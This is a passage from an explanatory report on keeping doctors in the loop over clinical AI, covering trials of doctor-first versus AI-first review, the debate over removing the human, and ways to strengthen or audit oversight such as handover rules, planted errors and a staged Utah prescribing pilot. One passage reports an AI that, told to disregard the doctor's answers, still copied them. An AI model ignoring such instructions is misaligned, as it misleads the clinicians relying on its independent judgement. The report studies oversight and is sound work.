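(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently by rounding its median of 89.5%.)

Both arrangements clearly helped the doctors, but neither did better than the AI alone. The differences between the assisted doctors and the AI were not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers. The doctor's involvement may therefore have brought a small benefit or a small loss. The trial does suggest that the large loss in the earlier study was avoidable, though the new participants were also more used to AI (only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier study).

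The overall difference between the doctor-first and AI-first groups could also be due to chance, as the interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of doctor-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to patient care. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that clinicians benefited more when they considered the case and the AI's output together.

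These results do not justify always having the AI go first. Relying on an AI that scores close to 90% usually helps, and the researchers planted no errors in its output, but the same reliance could do a lot of harm when the AI is failing. Even in this study, among doctors who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, although it rose in 52.

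Going second also affected the AI, which received the doctor's answers along with the case and was sometimes influenced by them even when instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. When the AI copies the doctor's diagnoses, the problem of correlated errors returns.

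### The dispute over removing the human

The case for letting an AI act alone begins with these averages. If the AI is the better judge, a review meant to protect patients harms those whose correct treatment the doctor changes for the worse. Review also delays treatment and takes the doctor away from other patients. Where there is no doctor, as in a remote village, the alternative to an unsupervised AI may be no expert help at all. Medicine already allows implanted defibrillators to deliver shocks without a doctor approving each one.

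This argument is most convincing for narrow tasks in which the software has all the relevant information, mistakes are easy to reverse, and somebody measures the results. Deciding the order in which radiologists read scans is a good example, as long as they still read every scan.

An AI could also handle some cases alone and leave clinicians only those where they are likely to help. Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* proposes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to rely on a predictive AI or defer to a clinician, based on which is likely to be more accurate. The developers worked with a hypothetical medical setting. The approach fails if the system assigns high confidence to the cases it gets wrong.

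People who want to keep a clinician on every task argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure. They object that it treats all errors alike, that it comes from tests in which the AI received the information it needed, and that removing the clinician on the basis of it would leave nobody responsible for the patient. Disagreement about removing the clinician is mostly about how much weight these three objections deserve.

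#### Rare catastrophic errors

Suppose an AI treats 1,000 patients and makes 50 minor errors and two fatal ones. With a doctor reviewing it, there are 65 minor errors and one fatal one. Accuracy falls from 94.8% to 93.4%, but one fewer patient dies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* also acknowledges that it may be right to include people who lower average performance if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

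Nobody knows whether doctors do this in emergency care. The Imperial College doctors stopped most of the extreme doses, which suggests that people help prevent obvious, dangerous errors, though a fixed upper limit in the pump would also prevent some of those. A missed diagnosis is much less obvious, and the evidence on rare targets suggests that reviewers become less likely to object as errors become rarer.

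The studies of AI alone are no more reassuring. Brodeur and colleagues counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that matter most not to overlook, in each list of possible diagnoses for 18 teaching cases at triage. An early version of o1 had a clear lead in other tests, but here it included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4.

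Ruling out rare fatal errors would also take far more patients. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a fatal error in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 patients and find no fatal errors. The Boston experiment had 76 patients, and the Wharton simulation had 240 runs but only four patients. Running the same case 60 times does not show how the AI would handle a patient with a different condition.

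#### Information missing from the record

Much that matters in an emergency never appears in the record. Experts quoted by the Science Media Centre said that text-based tests leave out things such as physical examination, team coordination and conversations with frightened families. Newer models can also interpret images and sound. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) found conflicting evidence about how well models that combine images and text diagnose by themselves. They also found that physicians who used these models did better than physicians who did not.

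This objection supports keeping a person at the bedside more strongly than it supports giving that person the final say. A nurse could examine the patient, enter what she finds and leave the choice of treatment to the AI. Such a nurse would have helped at Wharton, where the AI skipped most of the recommended conversation. But she may notice something that the system has no field for, or notice something after the AI has chosen a treatment. She then needs the power to stop the treatment, even if she could not have chosen a better one herself.

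#### Who answers for harm

If an AI acts alone and a patient dies, the family can't hold the software to account. Strong and colleagues found agreement across 13 papers that responsibility should stay with the clinician, even where AI improves performance. They also describe a mismatch between responsibility and control, because clinicians remain liable for decisions increasingly shaped by vendors, developers and workflow designers.

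A named clinician gives the family someone to question, but her name on the chart does not make the treatment safer. If she has no time to check the AI and is worse than it at the task, she is in the "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. A hospital or manufacturer could accept liability for an AI that acts alone, as manufacturers already can for faulty devices, and would then have a financial reason to find its errors. Until one of them accepts it, removing the clinician would also remove the person whom patients can most easily hold responsible, however accurate the AI is.

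## Ways to make the human check work better

A hospital that keeps a doctor responsible for an AI's recommendations can try to help her check them better. According to Gaube and colleagues, she can spot a problem only if the right information is available, she notices it and she interprets it correctly. To act on the problem, she needs authority, skill and an intervention that is feasible in the time she has. Improving one of these conditions can leave the others unchanged. For instance, a longer explanation on the screen won't help a doctor who has no time to read it.

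### Explaining the advice

Doctors find it hard to judge advice when they can't see the reasons for it. Explanations show those reasons, which should help doctors spot bad recommendations. For example, if the screen shows that the AI recommends more noradrenaline because of one low blood pressure reading, the doctor may think to check the sensor.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this hope in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the experiment with a deliberately biased AI mentioned earlier. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each saw nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according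 to The Hospitalist.

With ordinary predictions and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With biased predictions it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of pneumonia. But a highlight shows only where the software found its evidence, and a clinician who trusts the software may assume that it found something meaningful there.

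Jabbour's team finished collecting data in January 2023, before hospitals had much experience with language models, which can give explanations in prose. Later experiments, including the one with hotel reviews and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, suggest that explanations help people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did well with an AI that set out where it agreed and disagreed with them, but every doctor who used the AI got this analysis, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that nobody yet knows which format of explanation works best for physicians.

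Explanations also take time to read. If a doctor spends 20 seconds on each one, 1,000 recommendations take her about five and a half hours. If 50 of those recommendations are wrong and the explanations help her catch five more than she otherwise would, she spends over an hour reading for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile for a lethal overdose but not for a clumsy sentence in a letter. The explanations most likely to be worth reading are those she can check against the patient faster than she could work out the answer herself. For example, if she read "Pressure 52, sensor last levelled six hours ago", she could go straight to the sensor and check its height.

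### Prompts to think

Asking the doctor for her own answer before she sees the AI's is meant to stop the AI's answer from anchoring hers. The evidence for this is weak, since judging first made no difference overall in the heart-sound trial. This prompt also takes the most time, because she has to work through the whole case without the AI's help. A hospital could instead ask for a first answer in a random tenth of cases. That would do little to protect patients in the other cases, but it would show how often doctors abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

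A nudge is a less demanding kind of prompt that leaves doctors' choices open but changes what they have in mind when they choose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, showed that wrong advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. The same team's randomised trial of June 2026 tested a nudge on 72 physicians, who judged six written cases with recommendations from a language model. The nudge combined information about the model's general accuracy with a colour beside each recommendation to signal confidence in it. A comparison group saw only the recommendations.

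The trial's main question was whether the nudge makes physicians accept fewer wrong recommendations. A hospital would also need to know how many more correct ones they reject. Suppose a nudge cut acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20% and acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 80%. In an experiment where half the advice was wrong, this would look like a clear success. In a hospital where 5% of the advice was wrong, physicians would reject ten more wrong recommendations in every 1,000, but also 95 more correct ones.

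A trial of this size can also detect only a large effect. If half the cases came with wrong advice, each group of 36 physicians would make 108 decisions on those cases. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same physician, these would provide about as much information as 90 independent decisions. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the nudge changed the acceptance of wrong advice by roughly 20 percentage points or more.

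The nudge's general accuracy figure and colours take seconds to read, which suits an emergency department. But the accuracy figure becomes misleading once the model or the patients change, and the colours help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong and doctors respond to them. The Swedish dispatchers followed recommendations about equally often whichever colour the software showed.

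### Sending doubtful cases to the right person

An AI can decide the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a doctor, instead of displaying its uncertainty and relying on her to respond. She then can't overrule correct answers in the cases it decides, and she no longer has to search for rare errors among hundreds of good recommendations.

Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 1,000 patients needs the resuscitation room. It reports 95% confidence for 700 of them and 60% for the other 300, and its predictions are correct at exactly those rates.

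| | AI sure (700 patients) | AI unsure (300 patients) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 right (95%) | 180 right (60%) | 845 |
| Doctor alone | 595 right (85%) | 225 right (75%) | 820 |
| AI hands over when unsure | 665 right | 225 right | 890 |

Handing some cases from the AI to the doctor works better than letting either decide every case alone, because each decides the cases they are better at. At two minutes a patient, the doctor also spends 10 hours instead of the 33 needed to review every patient.

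The AI should not hand over every case in which she is slightly better, because her time and the patient's wait have a cost too. Let p be the AI's chance of being right, d the doctor's chance, L the harm done by a wrong answer and c the cost of involving her, in the same units as L. The AI should hand over when

(d − p) × L > c

If a wrong answer counts as 100 units of loss and involving the doctor counts as 5, the handover is worthwhile only if her accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than 5 percentage points. In the unsure group it is 15 points higher, so the handover is worthwhile. If she were right about only 63% of those patients, she would still be more accurate than the AI, but not by enough to justify the handover.

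The rule needs d as well as p, because an AI that hands over whenever its own confidence is low may send the doctor cases that she finds even harder. She should also form her own answer before seeing the AI's. If she sees the AI's 60% guess first, she may move towards it, which would reduce the gain shown in the table.

#### When the AI is confidently wrong

Suppose 100 of the 700 "sure" patients are elderly people with sepsis but no fever, a pattern rare in the AI's training data. The AI still reports 95% confidence but is right about only 50 of them. The doctor would have been right about 85, but she never sees them.

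The hospital can't solve this by making the AI hand over cases more readily. The AI's confidence is the same for these 100 patients as for the other 600, so any threshold that sends these patients to the human reviewer also sends the rest. A badly placed pressure sensor, which the software also can't detect, causes the same problem.

Somebody therefore also has to check a few of the cases where the AI is confident. If the doctor reviews a random 5% of the 700, she will see 35, including about five of the elderly patients with sepsis, and the AI will be wrong about two or three of those. The review will come too late for most of the other misjudged patients, but it may be enough to alert staff to the problem.

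#### Second opinions

A second doctor helps when the first one is unsure or lacks experience. Suppose two doctors check every dose, either can stop it, and each stops 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones (the Imperial rates). About 3% of unsafe doses would get past both doctors if their judgements were independent, and about 7% if their judgements had a correlation of 0.3. But they would also stop 50% of safe doses in the first case and 43% in the second, and every case would need two doctors.

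Calling the second doctor only when the first objects to the AI's dose would have the opposite effect. If she has the last word, she can release some of the safe doses he stopped needlessly, but she never sees the unsafe ones he let through. The better arrangement depends on whether the hospital is more worried about missed errors or needless stops.

Two overseers can also each rely on the other. In an example of AI used in hiring, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two people who were both formally assigned to oversight. A hospital can reduce this risk by having the second doctor judge the dose without knowing what the first decided, though this requires a full second assessment.

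### Loosening oversight in stages

When a hospital first installs an AI, nobody knows how often it will be wrong there. Reviewing all of the AI's decisions at the start gives the hospital an estimate, and if the estimated error rate is low, reviewing fewer of them later saves time. Utah is testing such a plan outside emergency care. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

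| Stage | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the patient gets the prescription |
| 2 | Up to 500 | After the AI has issued it, for every case |
| 3 | Later patients | After the AI has issued it, for a sample |

Descriptions of the plan differ in some details. According to the company's own post, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians will independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and a 10% sample will be reviewed every month in the last. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. The company also says a physician will review every case with a side effect or an escalation. That should find more problems per hour of review than a random sample does.

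To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two targets are less strict than they sound. With 100 patients, an AI that physicians agree with 93% of the time in the long run still has a 29% chance of reaching 95%. No serious adverse events among 500 patients would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 170.

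Physicians can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. A physician who sees the AI's prescription before forming her own view may agree out of automation bias. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical advisor. A stricter test would have some physicians prescribe without seeing the AI's choice.

#### What a sample can find

If a share e of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong prescription is

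1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Prescriptions reviewed | 5% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

An AI that is wrong one time in 20 will almost certainly make at least one error in the first 100 patients, but one that is wrong one time in 100 will quite often make none. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably go undetected through the first two stages.

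These are the chances that the sample contains an error, which the physician may still miss. If she notices only half of the errors, e in the formula must be halved, and her chance of finding at least one among 100 prescriptions at a 1% error rate falls from 63% to 39%.

Errors may also cluster in particular treatments. If the first 100 patients got five treatments equally often, physicians would review only 20 prescriptions for each. If the AI prescribed one of those treatments wrongly 5% of the time, there would be a 36% chance that the 20 reviewed prescriptions contained no errors. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, handles this better. Physicians there check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and later about 10% of prescriptions at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

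Reviewing only a sample of an AI's prescriptions does more to measure how well the AI performs than to protect its patients. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample will contain one of the ten on average. The other nine patients depend on complaining themselves, or on the sample revealing a fault in time to help them. At three minutes a prescription, a physician would spend five hours a month reviewing the sample, compared with 50 hours reviewing everything.

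#### From acne to emergencies

Reviewing a prescription afterwards is reasonable for acne, because a physician can usually replace a poorly chosen cream before it does much harm. A later review would not help a patient whose blood pressure collapsed an hour ago. An emergency department could use the first stage for noradrenaline doses, but moving to the second stage, where review happens afterwards, would leave the person watching the pump as each patient's only protection. The department could more safely loosen its checks on the order in which scans are read.

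Utah's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The company must report to the state every month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the office's director gave the number of patients and their outcomes as examples of what it reports. Those figures would not show how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

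Utah has since drafted rules for clinical AI in general, which it hopes to put to its legislature in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot meets that definition, which is clearer than Article 14 of the European AI Act about when the check must happen. But a doctor can review every output in time and still miss most of the errors, so hospitals also have to test how well doctors catch them.

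### Testing the overseer

#### Training on the AI's failures

Doctors who know that AI makes mistakes may not know what those mistakes look like. Training could show them the failures of the system they use, such as its response to a misplaced sensor, and let them practise with feedback. Gaube and colleagues recommend both training that directs attention to the relevant signs and feedback on past outcomes.

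There is little evidence that training works, and the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had no untrained comparison group. General courses also take a lot of time, since 20 hours each for 50 doctors is 1,000 hours away from patients. A half-hour session with 20 cases would take 25 hours in total and could also serve as a test. If half of the practice cases contain errors, the trainers should tell doctors how rare errors are on the ward, or the doctors may reject too many good recommendations.

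#### Planting errors

Doctors expect errors in training, so a hospital can plant errors in ordinary work to see what they do when they aren't expecting any. The hospital has to keep those errors from reaching patients, for example by making sure that a dose accepted in a drill never reaches a real pump. It also has to count how often doctors reject correct recommendations.

One doctor's results on planted errors are too uncertain to use for ranking. If a doctor stops 15 of 20 planted errors, her measured stop rate is 75%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A department's pooled results are more useful, and doctors may cooperate more willingly if the hospital uses those results to fix the screen or the staffing instead of disciplining doctors. Each planted error takes as much of a doctor's time as a real one, plus the time for a short explanation afterwards.

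#### Comparing drafts with signed records

When an AI drafts text for a doctor to correct, the hospital can study real errors without planting any, provided that it keeps the raw draft. Software that counts the doctor's edits can't detect the errors she missed, because she left that text unchanged. This was the case with the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the paediatric discharge trial.

Take two doctors who each sign 100 drafts containing 40 errors:

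| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 120 | 35 |
| Edits that corrected an error | 10 | 35 |
| Errors left in the record | 30 | 5 |

Doctor A made more than three times as many edits as Doctor B, but most of them changed the style, and she left six times as many errors. The number of edits can therefore be a misleading measure of diligence. A fall in that number is also ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

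To measure missed errors, an auditor has to compare the raw draft with the patient's chart or a recording of the consultation, and mark the errors before seeing the signed version. She can then count which errors the doctor corrected and which remain. She should also look for errors that the review introduced, where the doctor changed a correct statement to an incorrect one.

Auditors miss errors too, and a second auditor makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose one finds 30 errors in a set of drafts and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second auditor then found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all errors, there were 24/0.6 = 40. Together they found 36, so they missed about four. This assumes that they miss errors independently. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the true total is higher, and the doctors' stop rate is lower than the audit's estimate.

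At 15 minutes a draft, two auditors would need a combined 50 hours to each review 100 drafts, so a hospital would do this for a sample a few times a year. Somebody also needs the power to act on the result. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor. They warn that productivity targets can undermine this oversight by rewarding staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. A hospital that audits its doctors for missed errors but judges them every day on speed should expect them to put speed first.
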